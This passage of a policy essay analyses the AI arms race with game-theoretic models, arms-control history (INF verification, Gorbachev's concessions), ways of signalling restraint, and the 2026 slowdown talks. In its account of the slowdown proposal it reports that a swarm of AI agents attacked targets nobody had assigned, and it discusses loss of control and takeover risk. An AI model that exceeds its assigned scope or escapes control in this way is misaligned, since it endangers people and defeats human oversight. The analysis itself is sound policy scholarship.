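- *c* is the cost to each country if either accelerates. It covers loss of control, misuse and war.

If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3. One country's payoffs are then:

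| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 6 | 4.4 − *c* |
| **Accelerate** | 7.6 − *c* | 6 − *c* |

If the rival holds back, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 per cent. This increase is worth 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, or in general (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). Accelerating also brings the cost *c*, which holding back would have avoided. If *c* is 1, the country accelerates whatever it expects the rival to do, and the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 3, it prefers to hold back as long as the rival does, so they are in a coordination game.

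If the rival accelerates, *c* appears in both of the country's payoffs. Accelerating is then better by 1.6 whether *c* is 3 or 3,000.

A country is rarely certain what its rival will do. On these figures, it should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is above 1.6/*c*. That threshold is 53 per cent if *c* is 3 and 10 per cent if *c* is 16. When the shared disaster is worse, a country can hold back with less confidence in its rival, because a country that accelerates needlessly would bring the disaster on itself. In the earlier coordination game, a worse outcome for the state that held back alone meant that it needed *more* confidence.

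Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race in which each country picks a pace, keeps to it until AGI arrives, and earns ordinary returns from its AI, such as sales, in the meantime. If *c* is 3 and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, mutual restraint breaks down when a country could earn about 0.16 more per round by accelerating alone. If the chance is only 1 per cent, an extra 0.014 is enough. Commercial profit can therefore end restraint that fear of catastrophe would otherwise have supported, most easily when AGI seems far away.

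### Tan's "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Tan's model covers the end of a race, when either side could deploy AGI. Suppose deployment costs 1, the AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and the side that comes second gets none of the prize. If the AGI is unsafe, both sides suffer damage *D*. With a prize of *V*, a state can expect:

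- from deploying first, 0.8*V* − 0.2*D* − 1
- from letting the rival deploy, −0.2*D*

The expected damage is the same in both cases, so it cancels out. Deploying first is better whenever the prize *V* is above 1.25, however large the damage *D* is. But deploying is worth more than zero only if 0.8*V* exceeds 1 + 0.2*D*.

| Damage, *D* | Prize at which states deploy | Prize that would justify deploying | Difference |
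|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 26.25 | 25 |

Tan calls the range between the two prizes the "suicide region". With a prize of 2 and damage of 10, a state expects to lose 1.4 by deploying. It deploys anyway because it expects to lose 2 if its rival deploys. Greater damage widens the suicide region without deterring anyone.

Nuclear deterrence works differently in Tan's account, because a state that does not attack suffers no retaliation. More destructive retaliation therefore makes a state more cautious. With the same numbers, the value the prize must exceed for the state to attack rises from 3.75 to 26.25 as retaliation becomes more destructive.

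The conclusion depends on comparing deploying first with coming second. It leaves out the case where neither side deploys and both get 0. The next table adds that case, again with a prize of 2 and damage of 10, and assumes that if both sides rush, each is equally likely to be first.

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0 | −2 |
| **Deploy** | −1.4 | −1.7 |

This is a coordination game, like the RAND model with a high *c*. A state should wait if it thinks the rival is more than about 18 per cent likely to wait. If the damage is 100, the threshold drops to about 1.5 per cent. Greater danger widens Tan's suicide region, but it also reduces the trust two states need to stay out of it.

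Tan replies that the RAND study describes the time before a race begins, whereas the suicide region applies once the race is under way and each side assumes the other will accelerate. The distinction is fair, but a government with good evidence of its rival's restraint would have no reason to make that assumption.

Tan's model does account for the difficulty of sustaining restraint, which a model of a single choice leaves out. If a state sees a 1 per cent chance each month that its rival will deploy, the chance over five years is about 45 per cent. But waiting can also make the technology safer. In Tan's formula for safety research, if a certain amount of time gives an 80 per cent chance of safe AGI, twice as much gives 96 per cent. With damage of 100, the prize needed to justify deployment then falls from 26.25 to about 5.2.

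As evidence, Tan points out that the race between the US and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction. This fits the model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that many of the people in charge did not believe the warnings or were thinking about customers.

### Believing that one's own AI is safer

Shared damage no longer cancels out if each side thinks its own AGI is safer than its rival's. Suppose a state gives its own AGI an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 70 per cent. With damage of 10, deploying first seems to prevent an expected loss of 1, which covers the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy even if the prize were almost nothing. With damage of 100, the apparent benefit of deploying first rises to 10.

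Tan calls this the "saviour premium", and it gives the people most worried about catastrophe the most reason to hurry. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Each has justified building advanced AI partly by the danger of leaving it to others, though they can't all be right that their project is the safest.

Tan's remedies change what the winner and loser receive. A regulator could make whoever deploys an uncertified system forfeit a deposit. For the best joint result, the deposit would have to be twice the damage, which Tan admits is impossible if the damage is global ruin. The winner could also share the prize. With damage of 10, giving the loser 40 per cent would be enough, and with damage of 100 it would take about 49 per cent. But a state with a decisive strategic advantage could break its promise to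 share and keep everything, which is the same problem as with the rising state's promise in a preventive war.

### When a state would stop alone

In both the RAND and Tan models, a second hurried project adds nothing to the danger of the first. If it does add danger, the shared loss no longer cancels out when a country decides how to respond to a rival that accelerates. In the RAND example, suppose the danger lowers each country's payoff by 1 if one country accelerates but by 4 if both do. If its rival holds back, a country gets 6.6 by accelerating and 6 by holding back. If its rival accelerates, it gets 2 by accelerating too and 3.4 by holding back. Each country now does better by accelerating only if the other holds back, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a game of chicken.

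*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect in its model. Each state either races or pauses to work on safety. A state that pauses may still win, but more slowly. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, while a winner that paused has none. A safe win is worth 1, and in the harshest version a safe loss is worth 0. A catastrophe lowers everyone's payoff by *C*.

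Take two equally capable states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible. If both race, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent. If one of them pauses, its chance of winning drops to 18 per cent, but the chance of catastrophe also drops, to about 12 per cent. The result depends on *C*:

| Cost of catastrophe, *C* | What each state does |
|---|---|
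| Below about 1.6 | Races whatever the other does |
| Between about 1.6 and 8.9 | Pauses if it expects the other to pause |
| Above about 8.9 | Pauses even if the other races |

A state that considers extinction ten times as bad as victory is good would therefore stop out of self-interest alone, even if its rivals continued. Critics of a moratorium often treat this as impossible.

Unequal states behave differently. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both did the same thing. When the leader pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing. For values of *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". A responsible leader could thus tempt a desperate rival into recklessness, at least if the rival fears catastrophe less than it should.

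These thresholds depend heavily on the assumption that careful work is perfectly safe. If a careful winner still lost control 10 per cent of the time, and the odds of winning stayed the same, stopping alone would reduce the total danger by less than one percentage point. The catastrophe would then have to be about 29 times as bad as victory is good, instead of 8.9 times. The 15 per cent figure for a hurried winner is also an estimate, based on surveys of AI researchers.

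Leaders' beliefs about *C* matter more than its true value. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived danger is rising. They cite opinion polls, the creation of government safety institutes, and the 2023 declaration at Bletchley Park in Britain, in which 28 countries acknowledged that advanced AI might cause catastrophe. Some of their evidence is out of date. For example, they cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The warning about human survival published in *Qiushi* in November 2026 is better evidence for their view.

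### The trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who accepts the usual case for racing should prefer that nobody race. If superintelligence could overpower every existing army, losing control of it would be fatal to the country that built it. AI would also have to improve very fast to give one country such a lead, leaving little time to learn how to control it. They also warn that rivals might attack the project and that the few people in charge of it might seize power at home.

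They call the result a trust dilemma, another name for the coordination game. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks the other is more than about 11 per cent likely to do so.

This argument doesn't require leaders to put humanity before their country. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If the government thinks Chinese domination would be as bad as extinction, it would build. It would hold back if it could cut the chance of China building it to below 10 per cent, or if, like Compton, it thought extinction much worse than defeat. If extinction were three times as bad as domination, a 10 per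 cent chance of extinction would outweigh a 20 per cent chance of domination.

The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* distinguishes the two games by whether a state would rather race alone or have neither side race. If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a state would rather race alone when the chance of losing control is below 10 per cent, and would rather neither side raced when it is above 10 per cent. How bad it would be to lose the race to the other side does not affect which game the states are in.

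Fear of losing still affects how states play a coordination game. Suppose the chance of losing control is 20 per cent and winning is worth 1. If defeat is worth −1, a state needs to be about 44 per cent confident that its rival will hold back before it will hold back too. If defeat is worth −10, it needs to be about 81 per cent confident. Advocates of racing who emphasise how terrible a Chinese victory would be are wrong to call the situation a prisoner's dilemma if they also accept that the risk of catastrophe is high. But they have identified a good reason why two states in a coordination game might race anyway.

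The two governments may also disagree about the risk. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something equally bad. Many other researchers think this highly unlikely. If American leaders put the chance at 2 per cent and Chinese leaders put it at 20 per cent, the United States would race regardless of what China did, and China could not get the mutual restraint it would prefer.

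Restraint should be easiest when a technology is very dangerous and offers little benefit. In 2024, for example, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research on "mirror bacteria", artificial organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules, which might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Their call is encouraging, but nobody was known to be counting on mirror bacteria for economic growth or military power.

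### Why more competitors usually make restraint harder

These calculations involve two players. The political scientist Kenneth Oye argued in "Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy" (1985) that cooperation becomes harder as the number of players grows. It takes more effort to find out what everyone is doing, at least one participant is more likely to cheat, and it is difficult to punish a cheat without hurting those who complied. If each rival is independently 95 per cent likely to hold back, the chance that all of them do is 95 per cent with one rival, 77 per cent with five and 60 per cent with ten.

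"Racing to the Precipice" (2016), by the philosophers Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, examines the effect on safety using a model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and decides how much speed to give up for safety. The fastest team wins, and its safety level is the chance that the world avoids disaster.

If every team knows the others' skill, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. With more teams, the best two are likely to be closer in skill, so the leader has less room for caution. The next table shows the average risk of disaster when each team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster and the gap between the most and least skilled possible teams is just large enough to offset the disadvantage of complete safety.

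| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

The percentages mean little, because they follow from very simple assumptions. Surprisingly, the risk rises when teams know how close their rivals are. A team without this knowledge stays somewhat cautious, because it might be well ahead or too far behind to win, but a leader that learns its rival is just behind drops its precautions.

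This need not contradict the usual view that openness calms a race, because governments can learn different things about each other. Armstrong and his colleagues consider knowledge of a rival's capability, whereas in the RAND model a government would benefit from knowing whether its rival is holding back. Ideally, an inspection would reveal a rival's restraint without revealing its progress, though that would probably be hard to arrange.

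### More nuclear powers

Scholars have debated the effect of the number of competitors for much longer in the nuclear case. Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist, proposed in 1981 that the slow spread of nuclear weapons might make the world safer. He argued that a few bombs are enough to make an attacker fear retaliation, and that this fear makes leaders careful. Scott Sagan replied that the weapons are in the hands of military organisations, which have routines, rivalries and blind spots. He added that new nuclear states might have vulnerable forces, weak safeguards or officers who favoured preventive war.

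Waltz and Sagan were partly talking about different dangers. Waltz's argument concerns deliberate attacks, which the threat of retaliation can deter, but that threat can't deter the accidents that worried Sagan. If each nuclear state had a one in a thousand chance each year of causing a nuclear disaster by accident, the chance of at least one over fifty years would be about 10 per cent with two such states and 36 per cent with nine, the present number. More nuclear states might therefore mean fewer wars but more danger overall. Sagan's worry applies more easily than Waltz's argument to AI that might escape control, because each additional careless developer is another chance for something to go wrong.

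Three large nuclear powers also have more trouble agreeing on force levels than two do. Two countries that want equal forces can stop at any number. But if three countries each want as many warheads as the other two combined, each needs 2,000 when all have 1,000, and 4,000 when all have 2,000. The strategist Andrew Krepinevich raised this difficulty in "The New Nuclear Age" (2022), as China's arsenal grew towards those of the United States and Russia. Moscow's demand that any new agreement count NATO's combined forces involves similar arithmetic.

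A third power makes planning harder even for a country that wants only a second-strike capability and so doesn't need to match its rivals' arsenals. Suppose the country has 400 launchers and either rival could destroy half of those it attacked. The country would have 200 left after an attack by one rival, but only 100 if both attacked in turn. It might build more launchers to prepare for a joint attack even if it thought one very unlikely.

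### Two states and several companies

The distribution of computing power makes an AI race look like a contest between two countries, but from inside the industry it looks like a crowded market. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that states, companies and researchers are running several overlapping races, but they assume in their model that governments set the pace. Companies currently set much of the pace. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another in the United States, as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu do in China.

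Companies probably fear one another's success less than governments do, but a race among several mild rivals can be as dangerous as one between two enemies, because no team is far enough ahead to slow down. In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, when everyone knows every team's skill, five teams that each consider a rival's safe victory half as good as their own run an average risk of disaster of about 67 per cent. Two teams that see no value in a rival's safe victory run the same risk.

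Companies in the same country also differ from states because one government can make rules for all of them. No American company can safely assume that its competitors will stop for six months, but Congress could require them all to. If Washington and Beijing each controlled their own companies this way, a bargain among half a dozen or more developers would become closer to a bargain between two governments.

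Each government could also reduce the number of competitors by merging its companies into a single national project. This would end the race among those companies and perhaps give the project enough of a lead to take more care. But a rival would probably see it as a new Manhattan Project. It would also give control of the technology to the small group whose power at home worries Katzke and Futerman.

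## How rivals can reduce each other's fear

Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint may still race if neither is confident that the other will hold back. Promises alone may not give them that confidence, because a government that planned to exploit its rival would lose nothing by making the same promise. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk. Baliga and Sjöström found that talk alone could calm two rivals, but only if governments determined to arm were rare. A government that thinks its rival may well be dangerous needs better evidence than a promise.

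### Costly signals and Gorbachev's concessions

For a costly signal to work, a hostile state must stand to lose more than it would gain by sending it, though a peaceful state may lose fairly little. Suppose a reputation for peacefulness is worth 5 to any government, through trade and lower military spending. A government that wants only security loses 2 by pulling its tanks back from a border, because it gives up a little protection, while one planning an invasion loses 10. The peaceful government gains 3 overall by pulling back, but the aggressive one would lose 5 overall, so it keeps its tanks where they are. If both lost only 2, both would pull back and the rival would learn nothing.

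A signal can also be too large. A peaceful government that gives up most of its army may invite an attack if it has misjudged its rival. The concession has to be big enough that an aggressive government would be unwilling to make it, but small enough that a nervous, peaceful government would still dare to.

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Kydd used this reasoning to explain the end of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, began with a cheap gesture. That August he suspended Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration dismissed the offer as propaganda, since the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests. His later concessions gave up much more:

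- In December 1987 he signed a treaty that required the Soviet Union to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States.
- In February 1988 he announced that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan, and the last of them left a year later.
- In December 1988 he told the United Nations that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. He asked for nothing in return.
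- In 1989 he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall without sending in troops.

Soviet tank divisions in East Germany would have led any invasion of western Europe. Kydd argues that a Soviet government that still hoped to dominate the continent would not have made concessions such as withdrawing some of these divisions, so Western leaders had good reason to trust Gorbachev more as the concessions accumulated.

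The main objection is that the Soviet Union could no longer afford its position, as the political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in "Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War" (2000). The economy had stagnated, the armed forces took perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of national output, and many Soviet officers and hardliners accepted that the country had to retrench. If so, the cuts were weaker evidence of peaceful aims, because an expansionist Soviet Union might have made them too. Suppose Washington had thought a peaceful and an expansionist Soviet Union equally likely, and that a peaceful one had an 80 per cent chance of making the cuts. If an expansionist one had only a 10 per cent chance, the cuts should have made Washington 89 per cent confident that Soviet aims were peaceful. If economic strain raised that chance to 60 per cent, Washington should have been only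 57 per cent confident.

Some American officials at the time reasoned this way and suspected that Gorbachev wanted a pause to rebuild. Soviet weakness probably explains why Moscow wanted to spend less, but it doesn't explain as well why Gorbachev let East Germany go, when earlier Soviet leaders had sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968.

The withdrawals were also reassuring because, without those divisions, the Soviet army would have found it much harder to launch a surprise attack, whatever its leaders' motives. This mattered because Gorbachev might not last. Dick Cheney, the American defense secretary, said in April 1989 that he expected Gorbachev to fail and be replaced by someone more hostile. A hostile successor could have quickly abandoned Gorbachev's promises, but moving the tanks back would have taken months, and NATO would have seen them coming.

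### What the INF inspectors could see

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846. The treaty also let each side inspect the other's missile bases, which Moscow had resisted for decades.

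Verification began with each side giving the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases. Inspectors then visited the listed sites to check the counts, watched crews burn, crush or blow up the missiles, and returned to confirm that the bases had closed. For thirteen years they could also make short-notice visits, up to twenty a year at first. They named the site only after arriving in the country, and their hosts had to get them there within nine hours.

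The INF Treaty's total ban made the inspectors' work easier because finding a single banned missile was enough to establish a violation. Under a limit of 500 missiles, an inspector who finds one has to know about 500 others before calling it a violation.

The hardest problem was a factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals. It had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles' first stages looked much alike from outside, so up to thirty Americans lived beside the factory and checked every departing vehicle big enough to carry an SS-20. An X-ray machine at the gate showed them a small part of the missile inside its canister, enough to tell which type it was without revealing the rest of the design. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on a rocket-motor plant in Utah.

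Washington had at first proposed even broader inspections, covering almost any suspicious site, but retreated in August 1987 after Moscow showed that it might agree. American intelligence agencies and weapons companies did not want Soviet inspectors in their buildings either.

The inspections ended on schedule in 2001, so neither side had inspectors who could settle the matter when the United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of having tested a banned cruise missile. Russia denied the accusation, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

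### Why inspection can make a state less safe

Washington's retreat in 1987 illustrates a problem that Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman analysed in "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020). An inspection has to reveal enough to catch cheating but not enough to help an attacker. For many weapons no inspection meets both conditions, so two states go on arming even though both would be better off if they made a deal and kept it.

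Imagine that an arms control agreement would be worth 8 to each side, and that cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught passes 50 per cent. The two sides can choose among three kinds of inspection:

| Inspection | Chance of catching a cheat | Harm from what the inspectors learn |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 20% | 1 |
| Visits to declared sites | 40% | 4 |
| Visits anywhere | 80% | 12 |

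Satellites and visits to declared sites don't catch enough cheating. Letting inspectors go anywhere would, but it does more harm than the agreement is worth, so the states don't reach one. More goodwill would not help much, because even an honest state loses 12 from such visits. The INF Treaty avoided the problem because inspectors could learn most of what they needed at a few bases and a factory gate.

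Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. In Iraq, the security services that hid weapons documents from United Nations inspectors also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who learned how the services hid the documents would also learn much about how to find and kill him. In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed some of the services' buildings, and newspapers reported soon afterwards that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the services. Iran has had similar reasons since 2025 to keep inspectors away from its uranium.

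Inspections are less dangerous for a state that can retaliate no matter what inspectors see. A country with missile submarines at sea can show inspectors its silos without giving them the means to disarm it. This is one reason to expect arms control to be easier between states that are already fairly secure and so need it least.

### Why AI is hard to inspect, and the proposed cartel

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply the same trade-off to AI in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They ask whether an inspector can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely the technology is used across the economy and the armed forces. Warships and merchant ships look different, so the parties to a treaty can count the warships. Nuclear reactors can serve either purpose, but they sit in a few special buildings, and an inspector who tours a power station learns almost nothing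 about the host's tanks or aircraft. AI is widely used, and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. The same model might plan deliveries for a supermarket or for an army, and an inspector could not find out which without learning the owner's secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject the popular idea of an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites.

One proposal is to change how AI is used so that inspectors can identify military systems. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" and agree on standards for putting AI into weapons. These standards might require military systems to carry a watermark, run on distinct hardware or follow particular safety protocols. Governments could then observe one another's military AI without searching every civilian data centre. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since members might charge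 governments higher prices, keep their access to valuable markets and get public help with compliance costs.

A cartel might make it easier to limit autonomous drones. It would do much less to reduce the fear that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, which Vaynman and Volpe set aside by assuming that no power will be far enough ahead for long enough to exploit its lead. They also expect companies to publicise their breakthroughs, but the withheld cryptography results of December 2026 suggest that companies won't always do so. A government planning to cheat would leave the watermark off, so the standard helps only if it is hard to build a good military system without following it. That seems doubtful when anyone can download and modify a capable Chinese model.

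### How a dominant state might show restraint

Even if rivals cannot inspect each other's AI, the state that expects to lead could try to persuade the others that it won't use its lead to destroy them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explore how the United States might do this. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten the survival of other countries even if AI would make that easy. Its purpose is to protect the United States from a preventive war, not to do China a favour, and they argue that it should be compared with alternatives such as a deliberate balance of AI capabilities.

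A state can attach four kinds of cost to a promise:

| Kind of cost | When the state pays it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | Disgrace after a public vow |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Research spending to make AI obey agreed rules |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continuing that research every year |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets some or all of the cost back if it keeps the promise | Assets left with a third party |

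Sunk and instalment costs are poor signals of restraint here. Suppose the United States would lose 10 in a preventive war with China. A restrained American government gains nothing from dominating China, while an aggressive one would gain 50. The restrained government would accept a loss of up to 10 to reassure Beijing and avoid the war. The aggressive government would accept a loss of up to 60, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to dominate, so it can match any sacrifice the restrained government would make. Gorbachev's tank withdrawals were a better signal because they hurt an aggressive state more than a peaceful one.

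Tying hands and reducible costs are more promising because they change what a government will want to do later. If domination carried a penalty of more than 50, even the aggressive government would hold back, so Beijing would not need to know which kind it faced.

Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is a severe form of the commitment problem of preventive war. A state may later gain so much power that any penalty it can arrange today for breaking a promise becomes too small to matter. A deposit of $1 trillion is about 3 per cent of a $30 trillion economy, but if AI made that economy ten times larger, the deposit would be only 0.3 per cent. Damage to the state's reputation could also become a weaker deterrent. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, particularly if the country seems to gain from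 it, and foreign governments can't do much to a state that no longer needs them.

The second obstacle is that a state's intentions may change once it gains power, which is called the type shift problem. Elections replace leaders, and leaders who sincerely meant to hold back may find they like getting their way. No official has ever held power on that scale, so a record of moderation under ordinary conditions is weak evidence of how they would use it. Suppose domination would be ten times as bad for China as a preventive war. China then has reason to attack if it sees more than a 10 per cent chance of domination. It could fully trust its rival's present administration and still attack because it saw a 20 per cent chance that the next one would turn aggressive.

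Both obstacles look easier to overcome when China is uncertain about the technology. If it sees an even chance that AI can deliver such dominance, and an even chance that the United States would achieve it first, the chance of an American advantage is 25 per cent. China then has reason to attack only if it thinks the United States is more than 40 per cent likely to abuse that advantage. An American policy that lowered China's estimate from 60 to 35 per cent might be enough to prevent the war, even though China would still have little trust in the United States. If China expects to catch up eventually, the reassurance needs to last only until then.

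#### Measures available now

Some of the measures Patell and Guest suggest need no new technology. AI developers could add respect for other countries' sovereignty to the documents they already write about how their models should behave. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint and reduce the secrecy around weapons that AI helps to design. Congress could insist on a say before a first strike, but it would have to word the law carefully. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. That definition might not cover an attack by AI-designed weapons, which might involve no soldiers in combat and be over in an hour.

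Each of these proposals is weak alone, and some could backfire. For example, a public rule about weapons designed by AI might lead Beijing to believe that the weapons already exist. The proposals also mostly concern the government, whereas companies are building the technology. Patell and Guest reply that foreign observers may not distinguish much between the two. They cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated DeepMind's success at the board game Go as evidence of American state power.

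#### Removing the option of domination

A more ambitious approach is to take steps that make domination impossible, which Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees. Developers might build AI that lacks the abilities needed to overpower another country, or that refuses to use them even when its own government asks. If rivals believed the guarantee, they would no longer have reason to fear being dominated.

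Nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI model is harmless, and users regularly get models to do things their developers tried to prevent. Rivals would have to check both that the known models were harmless and that no secret ones existed, so the problem of inspection would remain. A harmless model might still help to invent a material or a machine that generals could turn into a weapon, or help to build a successor without the guarantee. Requiring every model to pass the guarantee on to its successor might solve the second problem. But developers also want to be able to correct a model whose goals turn out to be wrong, and a badly chosen goal that nobody could remove would be very dangerous.

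Patell and Guest also consider three more speculative devices:

- **Escrow.** The United States would house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. An aggressor would have to hit the host and the rival at the same moment.
- **Active shields.** These are weapons that cannot fire first. A missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace is the easier version, since it only has to know where it is. A weapon that must judge whether its owner has been attacked is much easier to fool.
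- **Automatic degradation.** A first strike would trigger the loss of the attacker's own assets, for instance by cutting power to its military data centres.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a penalty of roughly this last kind. If a participant complained of a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, and the sanctions came back. But Iran was a weak state facing stronger ones. A state strong enough to dominate everyone might disable the mechanism. Patell and Guest also think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such mechanisms today.

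Even a well-designed act of restraint may not reassure a rival. Karl Mueller warns in the RAND collection that reputations change slowly, because foreign audiences can nearly always find some action that fits what they already suspect. He suggests that Beijing might worry less about a project the United States shared with its allies, even one that excluded China, if it thought the allies would moderate American aims.

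### Relying on resilience

The "Rideout" strategy that Frelinger and Mueller propose depends much less on what a rival believes than signals, inspections and guarantees do. The United States would make its AI industry harder to cripple and develop ways to counter whatever AI-enabled forces its rivals built, without trying to slow the race down. Frelinger and Mueller draw on the Cold War developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. In Schelling's terms, a country that can absorb a blow has less reason to strike first on an uncertain warning.

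A government can start on defensive measures without an agreement, and it loses little if its rival cheats. Most of these measures are also unthreatening. As Mueller points out, spare data centres and better cyber defences do little to help their owner attack anyone. Measures to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces are more ambiguous. A system that can blind an attacking drone swarm might also blind a defending one, so Beijing could see it as preparation for an attack.

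Resilience also does nothing about a danger that both sides share. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a superintelligence, spare data centres in Ohio would do little to protect Americans. The strategy would also not be enough if AGI gave its first owner overwhelming power. Frelinger and Mueller are betting that governments can keep up with rapid change if they have prepared for it. That is a reasonable bet if advances come unevenly over several years, but a poor one if they come within weeks.

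### Talks and slowdown proposals in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, American companies and the two governments made several promises about AI. None is a treaty.

| Promise | Could a rival check it? | Whom does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders' slowdown, 12 September | Outside evaluators can check some safety practices; nobody yet measures the pace | Anthropic, by its own choice, on evaluators only |
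| US-China incident channel and dialogue, 25 September | It can see whether anyone answers, but not what goes unreported | Neither government by treaty |
| White House accord, 29 September | Only as far as the auditors publish what they find | The companies that signed, voluntarily |
| Shenzhen talks, November | No | Nobody in writing |

Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who proposed the slowdown, gave two reasons for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

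Under the three-step plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow. Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic by November.

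Embedded evaluators are the part of the plan most like the INF inspectors at Votkinsk, since they can watch the work as it happens. But a company invites them in and can presumably ask them to leave. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution called the arrangement "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies settle and publish the terms. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, quote this remark and set out Amodei's four levels of possible agreement between governments, from the easiest to the hardest:

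1. a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons;
2. tests of new models before release, perhaps through a global standards body;
3. a "speed limit" on AI that develops improved versions of itself;
4. a substantial slowdown, or even a pause, in AI development as a whole.

Amodei argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing AI development from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compares the idea to Cold War limits on missiles. A speed limit would be harder to verify than those limits were. Satellites could count silos, but inspectors enforcing a speed limit would have to know how much of a laboratory's research its AI was doing, which is the kind of secret Vaynman and Volpe expect states to protect. Beijing also has little reason to rely on American evaluators at an American company, and Washington would be very unlikely to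 let Chinese evaluators in.

Chinese state media were unimpressed. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) pointed out that the same companies were still adding computing power, preparing new models and planning to sell shares, and concluded that they wanted to keep their hold on the market. This is unfair to people who have worried about AI for years, but a suspicious rival can be expected to discount words that commit the speaker to nothing. The proposal's terms gave China further reason for suspicion. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI", and the November essay calls for Washington to keep its export controls while it negotiates. To Beijing, that looks like an offer to slow down together with China permanently behind. An offer to relax some controls in return for inspections would have been more credible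 because it required a real concession, though it would also have strengthened a rival whose intentions the Americans doubt.

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to call the technology "super intelligence". Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House's announcement. According to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), Xi said the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI, jointly prevent its misuse and keep it under human control.

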